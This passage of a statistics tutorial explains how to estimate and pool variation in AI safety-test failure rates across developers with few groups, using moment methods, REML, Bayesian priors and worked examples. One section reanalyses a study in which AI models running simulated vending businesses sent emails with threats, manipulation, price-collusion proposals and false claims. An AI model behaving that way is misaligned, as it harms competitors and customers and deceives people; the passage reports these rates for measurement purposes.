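This is a moment estimate, which sets the observed mean squares equal to their long-run averages. It requires independent developers and models, but not a normal distribution.

Suppose four developers with three models each have average failure rates of 6%, 9%, 11% and 14%, and the failure rates of each developer's models have a standard deviation of 4 points. The averages have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. B is 34 and W is 16, so the estimate of τ² is 18/3 = 6 and the estimate of τ is 2.4 points. Using the standard deviation of the averages would overstate τ by nearly 40%.

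If developers have different numbers of models, K₀ = (N − ΣKⱼ²/N)/(J − 1) replaces K, where N is the total number of models. K₀ is slightly below the average number of models per developer.

### Restricted maximum likelihood

Most software for mixed models uses a likelihood method instead. Maximum likelihood estimates μ, τ and ω as the values that make the observed results most probable. With few developers, its estimate of τ tends to be too low because it measures each developer's deviation from an average calculated from the same data, and the data lie closer to that average than to the true one.

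Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this by using only the differences between results, which do not depend on μ. Suppose an evaluator has one average yⱼ per developer, with a known error variance vⱼ. REML then chooses the τ² that maximises

−½ [ Σ log(vⱼ + τ²) + Σ (yⱼ − μ̂)²/(vⱼ + τ²) + log Σ 1/(vⱼ + τ²) ]

where μ̂ is the average of the developers weighted by 1/(vⱼ + τ²). The sum of logarithms counts against a large τ², and the sum of squared deviations counts against a τ² too small to explain the observed spread. Ordinary maximum likelihood leaves out the last term, which pushes the estimate upwards.

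The computer tries many values of τ², recalculating μ̂ each time. *Design-Indexed Heterogeneity in Meta-Analysis* (2026), which proposes a model for differences between studies, fits its variances this way, searching over the logarithm of the basic variance to keep it positive. Such a search can't return exactly zero, so the program may print something like 0.0000001, which an evaluator should read as zero.

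When all developers have the same number of models, REML gives the same estimate as the moment method, except that it gives zero when the moment estimate is negative. Many programs offer only ordinary maximum likelihood for pass/fail data, so their estimates of τ on the logit scale are likely to be too low when there are few developers.

### Why the estimate is often zero

The moment estimate is negative whenever B is smaller than W. A variance cannot be negative, so evaluators report zero. With few developers this happens often, even when developers differ. The table gives the share of tests that would give an estimate of zero with three models per developer. Here ω includes the chance error in each model's rate.

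| Developers | τ is zero | τ is half of ω | τ equals ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 41% | 21% |
| 5 | 55% | 31% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 20% | 2% |

(Author's calculations, assuming normal distributions.)

With three developers and a τ half as large as ω, the moment method and REML both return zero in 41% of tests, and ordinary maximum likelihood does so in 53%. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) lists zero estimates, biased estimates and failures to converge among the known problems of maximum likelihood with very few groups.

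An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that developers are alike. With four families of about 11 models each, as in Nakao and Takemoto's analysis, the estimate would still be zero roughly 15% of the time if τ were half as large as ω (author's calculation).

A variance estimate of zero is less worrying when there are many groups and the variance is only a nuisance parameter. In one analysis of how well models' confidence matched their accuracy, with 4,410 observations, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* estimated almost no variance between simulated conversations. Refitting the model without the conversation effects gave nearly identical results for the quantities of interest.

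### How precisely τ can be known

The earlier interval for τ assumed that endless testing had confirmed the rates of developers A to D exactly. In general, if an evaluator knows the true averages of J developers, and these come from a normal distribution and have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for τ runs from

s√((J − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s√((J − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where the χ² values are the upper and lower 2.5% points of a chi-square distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

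| Developers | 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval if the estimate is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.1 to 25 points |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.4 to 11.5 points |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.8 to 7.3 points |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 3.0 to 5.8 points |

These are best cases, because real tests also have to estimate each developer's average. The upper limits are much further from the estimate than the lower ones because a few developers can easily have similar averages by chance, even if developers in general vary widely. Precision improves slowly as developers are added. With 50 developers, more than most evaluators could find, the interval would still run from 0.84 to 1.25 times the estimate.

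### Twelve models in Vending-Bench Arena

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice. It analysed 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which each model runs a vending-machine business and competes for the same customers. Each of the 20 runs covered a simulated year and usually had four models.

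An email counted as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to collude on prices or a verifiably false claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. Overall, 12.6% of emails were misaligned, and the rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%.

The comparison of families leaves out xAI, which had only one model.

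| Family | Models | Average misalignment rate | SD between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.24% | 12.67 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.19% | 12.82 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.86% | 4.62 points |

The three family averages have a standard deviation of 2.17 points, while the standard deviation within families averages 10.04 points, 4.6 times as large. Li and colleagues conclude from this ratio that family is "not the primary organizing variable for misalignment rates" and that most of the variation lies between versions within a family.

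The ratio overstates the contrast because it compares averages of several models with individual models, and averages vary less. If the families had identical true averages, the three observed averages would still have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and the ratio would be about 2 (author's calculation). The observed standard deviation is smaller, at 2.17 points, so these results show no sign of a family effect.

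The moment method makes the comparison properly. Combining the three within-family variances, weighted by degrees of freedom, gives

W = (4 × 12.67² + 2 × 12.82² + 3 × 4.62²) / 9 = 115

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The average of all 12 models is 13.10%, so

B = (5 × 2.14² + 3 × 1.91² + 4 × 1.24²) / 2 = 20

The F statistic, B/W, is 0.17 on 2 and 9 degrees of freedom (p = 0.84). K₀ is 3.92, so the moment estimate of τ² is (20 − 115)/3.92, or −24 squared points. Because this estimate is negative, an evaluator would report τ as zero.

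The 95% interval around that zero is wide, with τ running from zero to about 13 points. If τ is positive, F tends to be larger by a factor of 1 + K₀τ²/ω². At the upper limit, an F of 0.17 or less has a 2.5% probability, which requires a factor of 6.9 and so a τ of 1.2 times ω. This limit is approximate because the families have unequal numbers of models and ω is itself an estimate. All the calculations from these family figures are the author's own.

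Comparing specific values of τ leads to the same conclusion. An F of 0.17 is only 1.8 times as likely if τ is zero as if τ is 5.4 points, which is half the spread within families. The study also had little power to detect a family effect. If families differed as much as models within a family do, an F test with these numbers of models would detect the difference about 45% of the time.

The claim by Li and colleagues describes the 12 tested models well. Family accounts for under 4% of the squared deviations among their rates, and knowing that a model came from OpenAI instead of Google would have helped little in predicting its rate. But the results do not establish that family matters less than version in general. If τ were 13 points, families would differ more than models within a family do. An evaluator also could not use the study to rule out a large difference between these three companies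 and a fourth.

The family averages are also sensitive to single models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 38.1%. Without it, Anthropic's average would fall from 15.2% to 9.5% and go from the highest of the three to the lowest. The published standard deviations seem to divide by the number of models instead of one less, because the usual formula could not give a figure as low as 12.67 for five models when one is so far from the average. If they do divide by the number of models, F would be 0.13 and the upper limit would still be about 13 points.

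The number of emails per model ranged from 21 to 469. At a misalignment rate of 12.6%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for 469 independent emails and 7.2 points for 21. But emails from the same run are not independent, and the published interval for the overall rate, 8.9% to 16.6%, is three times as wide as it would be if they were. If clustering had the same effect on a model with 200 emails, its standard error would be about 7 points, and chance would account for over 40% of the variance within families. Some of the apparent variation between versions is therefore probably noise.

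Subtracting W removes this noise from the estimate of τ² if all families are measured about equally well. With such unequal counts, a better analysis would fit a mixed model to the individual emails, with effects for family, model and run. The study's regressions give each model a fixed effect, so they cannot estimate the variance between families.

The models also influenced one another. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the sender had recently received a misaligned email from the same competitor. The runs used fixed line-ups of competitors, so a model's rate depends partly on which models it faced, and a family could look worse because its opponents were aggressive.

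### Intraclass correlation and shares of variance

Many studies report the share of the variance that lies between groups instead of τ. This share is the intraclass correlation introduced earlier for repeated runs of a prompt. For developers, it is

τ² / (τ² + ω²)

and equals the correlation between the true levels of two models from the same developer. It is zero if a model's developer says nothing about its failure rate and one if all of a developer's models have the same rate. In the Vending-Bench Arena results, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.60, so families could account for anything from none to more than half of the variance between models.

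The share depends on what else the denominator includes. If τ and ω are both 0.5 on the logit scale, the developer's share of the variance between models is 0.25/0.50, or 50%. Some analyses use the variance between individual runs instead, which adds π²/3 = 3.29 to the denominator, the variance that a logistic model assigns to a single pass/fail result. The developer's share is then 0.25/3.79, or 7%. Both figures describe the same developers, so a report that gives a share should also state its denominator.

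The share also depends on which models the evaluator tested. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* measured how often six models failed to reproduce a word the user had given them. On the logit scale, the variance between models was 1.86 out of a total of 5.15, an intraclass correlation of 0.361. The correlation was 0.491 for correctly identifying where a word came from and 0.044 for ratings of how closely two words were related.

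The paper cautions that six models make these estimates imprecise. Even if each model's true level were known exactly, a 95% interval for the first share would run from 18% to 77%. The study's fixed-effect estimates for the six models imply that this share is 43%, but leaving out one model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 trained for low-precision arithmetic, lowers it to 23% (author's calculations). The six models came from only two families, so the study provides little evidence about differences between developers.

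Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, used model family differently. They tested 34 models from seven families on 200 radiology questions, under six conditions that varied the information supplied with each question. One outcome was high-risk error, a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm if a clinician acted on it. Another was dangerous overconfidence, a risky wrong answer that the model consistently repeated when asked again.

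Their analysis treated family and condition as fixed factors and divided the total squared deviation between them.

| Source of variation | Accuracy | High-risk error | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Family | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| Interaction of family and condition | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Remainder | 42% | 43% | 37% |

Wind and colleagues present this as a description of the tested models, not a significance test. This is sensible because shares from fixed factors do not estimate τ, and family would get a positive share even if it had no real effect. Assigning family names to models at random would, on average, give family up to about 9% of the variation in accuracy and high-risk error and up to about 10% of the variation in dangerous overconfidence (author's calculation). Only the 17% share for dangerous overconfidence is clearly above these levels.

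Condition's large share depends on which conditions the study included. In two of the six, the models received a clinician's explanation written with knowledge of the correct answer, in one case with a distracting sentence added. Average high-risk error was 2.6% and 3.5% in these two conditions and 9.6% to 12.0% in the other four. Without these two, condition's share of the variation in high-risk error would fall from 45% to under 5% (author's calculation). Wind and colleagues acknowledge that no hospital could routinely supply such explanations, so the smaller figure may be more relevant to a buyer choosing between realistic setups.

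How much models appear to differ also depends on the scale. The average standard deviation of high-risk error within families fell from 3.8 percentage points with no supporting information to 1.0 point with the clinician's explanation. Wind and colleagues conclude that good evidence sharply reduces variation among related models. But the average error rate also fell, from 12.0% to 2.6%, which left less room for differences in percentage points. On the logit scale, the spread was roughly 0.4 in both conditions (author's calculation). With 200 questions and an error rate of 2.6%, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, so even the remaining 1.0-point spread might not reflect real differences.

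### Intervals for τ

An evaluator comparing only a few developers should report an interval for τ alongside the estimate. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly because the uncertainty about τ is so lopsided. When the estimate is zero, many programs give no standard error at all.

If all developers have the same number of models, an interval based on the F statistic is exact for τ/ω, provided that the effects are normally distributed. The Vending-Bench Arena calculation used an approximate version. If an evaluator has only one average per developer, with a known error variance vⱼ, an exact interval is available from

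Q(τ²) = Σ (yⱼ − μ̂)² / (vⱼ + τ²)

At the true value of τ², Q follows a chi-square distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval contains every τ² for which Q lies between the 2.5% and 97.5% points of that distribution.

For developers A to D, these points are 0.22 and 9.35. At τ² = 0, Q is 12.3, which is above 9.35, so the interval excludes zero. Q falls to 9.35 when τ is about 0.5 points and to 0.22 when τ is about 7.4 points. The 95% interval for the spread between the developers therefore runs from 0.5 to 7.4 points, with an estimate of 1.7 (author's calculation). Four developers are enough to detect a difference but too few to estimate its size precisely. The interval is approximate because the error variances are estimates and low failure rates are not quite normally distributed.

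A profile-likelihood interval can be used for more complicated models. For each candidate value of τ, the computer maximizes the log-likelihood over all the other parameters. The 95% interval contains every τ whose maximized log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. Li and colleagues used profile intervals for their odds ratios because they work better than the usual approximation when outcomes are rare and clusters are few.

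The cutoff of 1.92 assumes that the estimate could fall on either side of the true value, which is impossible when the true value is zero. *Design-Indexed Heterogeneity in Meta-Analysis* gives a similar warning about another parameter in its model that can't go below zero. The problem also affects tests of whether τ is zero. If there were many developers and they were identical, the estimate would be zero in about half of all tests, so the correct p-value is half the usual chi-square p-value. With three developers the share is 58%, so halving is only approximate. Simulating the test with τ set to zero gives a better reference distribution.

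### Penalties that avoid zero

In 2013, the statistician Yeojin Chung and colleagues proposed a way to keep the estimate itself away from zero. Their method adds a penalty to the log-likelihood and maximises

log-likelihood(τ) + log τ

Since log τ falls to minus infinity as τ approaches zero, the penalised estimate is never zero. When ordinary maximum likelihood gives zero, the penalised estimate is typically about one standard error above zero. When the data contain plenty of information about τ, the penalty has little effect.

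Adding the penalty to REML for the Vending-Bench Arena families gives a τ of about 6 points instead of zero (author's calculation). This is not evidence that the families differ, because the method would give a positive estimate even if they were identical. A positive estimate does keep partial pooling from becoming complete pooling. But it is still a single value, and anything calculated from it ignores the rest of the interval from zero to 13. A Bayesian prior on τ can carry that uncertainty through to the final results.

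The penalty also does nothing to stop τ from becoming too large. *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (2022) examines the blme software package, whose default penalty for pass/fail data adds 1.5 log τ. This rules out an estimate of zero but not an infinite one, which can arise when, for example, some developers' models fail every run and the others never fail. The paper proposes a different penalty that falls to minus infinity as τ approaches zero or infinity, so the estimate is always positive and finite.

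### The average of very few developers

Sometimes an evaluator needs τ only to calculate the uncertainty of an average across developers. Medical researchers face the same task when they combine very few studies, and many use the Hartung–Knapp method. The conventional method gives each developer a weight wⱼ = 1/(vⱼ + τ²) and uses 1/Σwⱼ as the variance of the average. This treats the estimate of τ as if it were exact. Hartung–Knapp instead uses

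Σ wⱼ(yⱼ − μ̂)² / ((J − 1) Σwⱼ)

which also depends on how far the developers' results actually lie from their average. It replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with one from a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

For developers A to D, the weighted average is 5.1%. The conventional 95% interval runs from 3.1% to 7.1%, and the Hartung–Knapp interval from 1.8% to 8.4% (author's calculation). The wider interval is more realistic for a claim about developers in general, because four developers provide little information about τ.

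Hartung–Knapp can produce too narrow a margin of error when results agree closely by chance. In the Vending-Bench Arena study, the average of the 12 models is 13.1%. With τ estimated at zero, the conventional margin of error is 6.1 points. The Hartung–Knapp margin is only 5.6 points, even though its multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96, because the three family averages were unusually close together.

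A common modification prevents this by never letting the variance fall below the conventional one. The margin then becomes 13.3 points, and the interval runs from zero to 26%. With only two developers, the multiplier rises to 12.7 and the interval is rarely useful. The method can also give intervals that are too narrow when a few developers have very unequal amounts of data. An evaluator with three developers may do better to report their separate rates and make no claim about developers in general.

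## Estimating each developer's rate by partial pooling

Partial pooling gives Developer E, which had no failures in only 15 runs, a more believable failure rate than 0%. The weight given to E's own result depends on τ and on how precisely the evaluator has measured E.

### The pooling weight

Suppose developer j has a true failure rate θⱼ, and its observed rate yⱼ differs from θⱼ by a normal error with variance vⱼ. Suppose also that developers' true rates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior density of θⱼ is, apart from a constant,

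−(yⱼ − θⱼ)²/(2vⱼ) − (θⱼ − μ)²/(2τ²)

This is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when (yⱼ − θⱼ)/vⱼ = (θⱼ − μ)/τ². Solving for θⱼ gives the pooled estimate:

w × yⱼ + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + vⱼ)

The posterior variance is w × vⱼ, so the pooled estimate is also more precise than the raw rate.

For developers A to D, τ² is about 2.83 squared percentage points and the weighted average is 5.1%. C has 200 runs and an error variance of 1.92, so the weight on its own rate is 2.83/(2.83 + 1.92) = 0.60 and its estimate moves from 4.0% to 4.4%. D has 600 runs and a weight of 0.71, so its estimate moves from 7.5% to 6.8%.

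If τ is close to zero, so is the weight on each family's own record. Nakao and Takemoto noticed that Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters and suspected causes common to the family, but their mixed model attributed less than 0.1% of the remaining variance to families. With about 11 models per family, a family's own record would get a weight of about 1% at most (author's calculation), so partial pooling would remove almost all of any family effect.

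### Why pooling reduces the total error

In 1956, the statistician Charles Stein proved that, for three or more normal means with equal error variances, there is an estimator with a lower expected total squared error than the groups' own averages, whatever the true means are. He and Willard James later published a formula that shrinks all the averages towards a fixed value. If they are shrunk towards the overall average of the groups instead, the guarantee requires at least four groups, so it would not cover a comparison of three developers.

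Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the result famous in the 1970s with baseball. They used the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking the early averages reduced the total squared error from 0.077 to 0.022, but it did little to improve the prediction for the most exceptional player, Roberto Clemente. He started at 0.400, the formula predicted about 0.29, and he batted 0.346 for the rest of the season, roughly halfway between the two.

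The algebra explains both outcomes. If a developer's true rate is d points from the average, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of w²v + (1 − w)²d², compared with v for the raw rate. Across developers, d² averages τ², and the expected error of the pooled estimate simplifies to w × v, which is always less than v. For a particular developer, however, pooling makes the estimate worse on average if

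d² > 2τ² + v

For C, this happens if its true rate is more than 2.75 points from the average. If developers' rates are normally distributed, about one developer in ten has a rate that far from the average.

Partial pooling usually moves the most extreme result furthest, by an amount that depends on τ. Rubin (1981), in *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*, analysed experiments in eight schools that coached students for the SAT. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, and the gain of 28 had a standard error of about 15. The pooled estimate for that school would be about 10 if τ were 5 points and about 14 if τ were 10 points (author's calculation). Either figure is a better forecast than 28 if nothing else distinguishes the school from the other seven.

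### Five developers and a beta prior

The normal formula doesn't work for E, whose estimated error variance of zero would give its own result a weight of 1. A beta prior avoids this by working with the counts. A beta distribution with parameters 2 and 38 has a mean of 5% and carries as much information as 40 earlier runs with two failures. After x failures in n runs, the posterior mean is

(2 + x)/(40 + n)

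which gives the developer's own rate a weight of n/(n + 40). The table applies this to the five developers in the illustration.

| Developer | Failures / runs | Raw rate | Weight on its own rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/400 | 3.0% | 91% | 3.2% |
| B | 30/500 | 6.0% | 93% | 5.9% |
| C | 8/200 | 4.0% | 83% | 4.2% |
| D | 45/600 | 7.5% | 94% | 7.3% |
| E | 0/15 | 0% | 27% | 3.6% |
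| E, with three failures instead | 3/15 | 20.0% | 27% | 9.1% |

The estimates for A to D hardly change. E's rises to 3.6%, with a 95% credible interval from 0.5% to 9.9%, which is reasonable for a developer that has done well in very few runs. This prior has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, about twice the estimated τ of 1.7 but well within τ's interval of 0.5 to 7.4. A stronger or weaker prior would change E's estimate far more than the others.

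### A bad developer with few runs

The last row of the table shows the main danger of pooling, which can greatly underestimate a high failure rate when a developer has few runs. E failed 3 of 15 runs, an alarming 20%, but its pooled rate is 9.1%, only slightly above D's. The 95% credible interval, 3.1% to 17.9%, excludes the observed 20%. If E's true rate is 20%, the pooled estimate would average 15.7% after 100 runs and 18% after 260.

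Pooling can also make a bad developer look better than average. A developer with a true rate of 10% has a 21% chance of having no failures in 15 runs. Its pooled rate would then be 3.6%, lower than those of B, C and D.

These results are consistent with the formula being correct. If developers' rates follow the prior, few are as high as 20%, and three failures in 15 runs are more often due to bad luck than to a rate that high. With 15 runs, the pooled estimate has a lower expected squared error than the raw rate if the true rate is between about 1.2% and 18%. But squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and in a safety test, missing a dangerous developer is usually worse than being too harsh on a safe one.

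It also matters why E has only 15 runs. If the evaluator ran out of money, the prior may still be reasonable. But if E restricted access to its models, the evaluator has some reason to suspect a higher rate. E is then no longer exchangeable with the others, and using the same prior would reward it for limiting the test.

### The full model

The beta prior gives each developer a single rate, but a developer may have several models, which usually answer the same prompts as other developers' models. The reference model from the first section accounts for both by including developer, model and prompt effects on the logit scale. The evaluator fits it by treating the number of failures in n runs of developer j's model k on prompt i as binomial with probability pⱼₖᵢ, so zero failures need no special formula. A Bayesian analysis also places priors on μ, τ, ω and σ.

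Published analyses often include only some of these layers. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of whether chatbots abandon correct medical answers under pressure, uses random effects for questions and for five language models, with no developer layer. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats questions as random and models as fixed. According to the paper, the results depend on specifying the random effects correctly, which its own first attempt failed to do.

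Interactions can also be random effects. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, treats its interactions as random because there are hundreds of them. Estimating that many as fixed effects would overfit, whereas random effects shrink towards zero where data are sparse.

Pooling does not remove an error that affects every developer. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) demonstrates this for a different task, in which several companies' models supply estimates for a regression. A hierarchical model can account for each model's own bias, but not for a bias that all the models share. In a safety test, a judge that is too lenient with every developer lowers μ and makes all the pooled rates too low.

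### What a new model inherits

A developer's next model inherits the developer effect aⱼ. The evaluator has to estimate this effect from the models already tested, whose average also includes their own model effects. With K models, the pooling weight for the developer effect is therefore

τ²/(τ² + (ω² + v)/K)

where v is the error variance of one model's measured logit. Suppose τ and ω are both 0.5, the overall average is 5%, and the developer's tested models average 12.5%, which is 1.0 higher on the logit scale. If the evaluator has measured each model precisely, the forecasts for its next model are as follows.

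| Models tested (illustration) | Share of the deviation inherited | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0% | 1.3% to 17.4% |
| One | 50% | 8.0% | 2.5% to 22.4% |
| Four | 80% | 10.5% | 3.8% to 25.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 12.5% | 5.1% to 27.6% |

After testing one model, the evaluator can attribute only half of the deviation to the developer, no matter how many runs that model had. Even with unlimited models, the ranges remain wide because ω still applies to the next model.

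For an untested developer, the central forecast uses the overall average and any known predictors. In *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026), predictions for 20 hospitals left out of the fitting likewise used only the fixed effects, because an unseen hospital has no data from which to estimate its own effect.

If a developer has only one model, we can estimate only the sum of its developer and model effects from the data. *DEPART* leaves out one interaction term for a similar reason. It has only one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so that interaction would be indistinguishable from random error.

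The fitted model still produces separate estimates, because it divides the sum in the ratio τ² to ω². In the illustration, that ratio is 1 to 1 and the forecast for the next model is 8.0%. If τ² were one eighth of the combined variance, the forecast would be 5.6%, and if it were seven eighths, 11.2%. When every developer has only one model, the test results cannot help an evaluator choose between these forecasts, because the division comes entirely from the priors on τ and ω.

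### HiBayES and its evidence for small samples

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES is the most developed version of this approach for AI tests. Luettgau and colleagues claim that it gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their published software reads logs from Inspect, the institute's program for running AI tests, and fits hierarchical Bayesian models to them.

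One of the paper's examples compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. The overall estimate lies midway between them, whereas the reasoning questions would dominate a simple average over all the answers. Another example nests topics and benchmarks within two language models, and the benchmark estimates shrink slightly towards the estimates for their topics. Both examples have thousands of answers, so they give little evidence of how the method performs on small samples.

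The low-data example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Luettgau and colleagues tested four models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, with ten repeats per task. Most tasks had success rates of 0% or 100%. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted the data better than a binomial model.

Ten repeats per task is a small sample, but the dataset has 11,650 observations in total, and its 165 tasks provide plenty of information about how much tasks vary, which partial pooling relies on. Five developers would provide very little information about τ. The evidence therefore covers cases with few runs per group, but not cases with few groups. The GAIA analysis does estimate the spread between models, from only four models, but the paper does not check such estimates on simulated data with known values. The analysis also has no developer layer,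 and the paper leaves predicting one model's results from another model by the same developer to future work.

Other AI evaluations leave the same gap. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical models to decide when a test has enough runs. It argues that partial pooling is more stable than complete pooling or no pooling when prompts have unequal numbers of runs, but its example has 100 prompts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) has only five laboratory tasks, so it is closer to a comparison of developers. It fitted models with and without pooling across tasks and chose the pooled version by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores predictions of results left out of the fitting. Leaving out single results doesn't test predictions for new groups. An evaluator would have to leave out whole developers to test those, and five developers would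 allow only five such tests.

Evaluators should be careful about copying the prior from the Claude example in HiBayES. That example gives the spread between its two subjects a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 on the logit scale. The two success rates differ by about 1.8 on that scale, but the prior hardly matters there because the example has thousands of answers. It could matter a great deal in a comparison of developers. If τ, the spread between developers, were 0.1, the rate observed in A's 400 runs would get a weight of only about 10% in A's estimate (author's calculation).

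Luettgau and colleagues declare two models equivalent when one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. With the beta prior, E's interval of 0.5% to 9.9% contains both A's (1.8% to 5.0%) and D's (5.5% to 9.5%). Under this rule, E would be equivalent to both A and D, even though A and D would differ from each other (author's calculation). For a developer with few runs, a wide interval shows only that the evaluator does not know the rate.

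### A parallel from disk drives

Hard drive data have a similar structure, since each manufacturer sells several models and some models have much longer records than others. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, analysed 504,624 drives of 99 models at the storage company Backblaze. The drives had 31,881 failures, counting drives removed because they seemed likely to fail.

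Each drive model has a multiplier that scales a common failure rate. Before seeing any failures, Amer and Long assume that the multiplier follows a gamma distribution with mean m and precision α, where a higher α means less variation between drive models. If a drive model then has D failures when the common rate would predict M, its pooled multiplier is

(α + D)/(α/m + M)

They estimate α at 1.32. The table shows the results when m is 1.

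| Failures | Expected failures | Raw ratio | Pooled multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.88 |
| 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.99 |

(The rows with 2 and 200 failures are Amer and Long's examples; the other two are the author's calculations.)

The last three drive models all failed twice as often as expected, but pooling treats two failures as weak evidence and 200 as strong evidence. Seagate's ST3000DM001, a notoriously bad model, kept a multiplier of 6.87 because it had 1,708 failures. With the same ratio of observed to expected failures but only two failures, its multiplier would have been about 4.4 (author's calculation).

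The analysis includes only four manufacturers, and it gives each one a fixed coefficient rather than estimating a variance between them. The prior mean m for a drive model depends on its manufacturer's coefficient, its capacity, its year of introduction and whether it contains helium. Compared with a similar Seagate drive, the prior mean is 0.20 times as high for an HGST drive and 0.35 times as high for a Toshiba drive. An evaluator with four AI developers and many models could use the same structure to compare the developers, but it would not provide a forecast for a fifth.

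Knowing the manufacturer and specifications was not enough to predict new drive models' failures well. Over nine test years, the prior means implied 769 failures among newly introduced models, but only 126 occurred. Most of the error came from two Seagate models in 2020, which had 43 failures against a forecast of 587. A forecast that included the prior's full uncertainty performed better than any single expected number. This supports giving a wide range for a developer's next model, even if the developer's earlier models have long records.

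Forecast ranges were much too narrow when the analysis ignored variation between years. For drive models with plenty of data, ranges meant to contain 95% of annual failure counts contained 44%. They contained 92% when the analysis allowed for changes across the whole fleet and for unusual years in individual drive models. AI models can also change after a test, for example when a developer updates its safety filter, and a forecast based on one round of testing doesn't account for such changes.

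Unlike Luettgau and colleagues, Amer and Long also tested their method on simulated data with known true values. For drive models with many drives, the 95% intervals for the cumulative failure rate over five years contained the true value 95% of the time. The intervals for the multiplier alone contained the true multiplier only 48% of the time, because they ignored uncertainty about the common rate. A comparison of a few developers would probably have the same problem, since the average across developers is uncertain. Reporting a developer's failure rate is therefore safer than reporting its deviation from the average.

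### Remedies for too much shrinkage

A normal distribution implies that extreme rates are very rare, so it pulls extreme developers' estimates strongly towards the average. A t distribution has heavier tails and pulls them less. Suppose the average rate is 5%, τ is 0.5 on the logit scale, and a developer fails 12 of 40 runs, or 30%. The developer's most probable rate is 16.6% with a normal distribution and 24.7% with a t distribution that has the same scale and four degrees of freedom.

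But heavy tails make little difference to the estimate for a developer with very little data. For E with three failures in 15 runs, the normal distribution gives 7.7% and the t distribution 7.6%, because the result is not extreme enough, given so few runs, for the tails to matter. The evaluator also has to choose the degrees of freedom, because a few developers provide too little data to estimate how heavy the tails should be.

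A mixture distribution can keep E's pooled rate closer to its observed rate when E fails unusually often, while barely changing the estimate when E has no failures. Suppose the evaluator assigns an 80% probability that E's rate comes from the beta prior and a 20% probability that E is different, in which case any rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After three failures in 15 runs, the probability that E is different rises to 27%, and its pooled rate is 13.0%, compared with 9.1% with the beta prior alone. If E has no failures, the probability falls to 3% and the pooled rate is 3.7%, almost the same as with the beta prior alone.

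Yuan, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies*, extend this idea to drug safety. They criticise earlier methods for borrowing equally from every past trial. Their model clusters groups of patients, favours clusters whose members have similar characteristics, and averages the results over the possible clusterings. Five developers can be clustered in only 52 ways, so a computer could consider them all. However, five failure rates provide little evidence about which clustering is right, so the results would depend largely on the prior. Under one standard prior with a concentration parameter of 1, each developer has a 20% chance of being alone in its cluster.

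Developer-level predictors change the value towards which each estimate is shrunk. If E is an open-weight developer, an evaluator could pull its estimate towards the average for open-weight developers instead of the average for everyone. In the Backblaze data, the predictors reduced the unexplained variance between drive models by 60%. That analysis estimated six coefficients from 99 drive models, but with five developers, an evaluator can use one predictor at most.

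The simplest remedy is to publish each raw rate beside the pooled one, with the number of runs and the weight on the developer's own data. In the version of the table where E has three failures, a reader would see a raw rate of 20%, a pooled rate of 9.1% and a weight of 27%. From these figures the reader could tell that E needs more testing, whichever prior the evaluator prefers.

### Computation when τ is close to zero

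Software usually fits the full model by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through possible parameter values in small steps and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The results are often inaccurate when τ may be close to zero, as is common with few developers.

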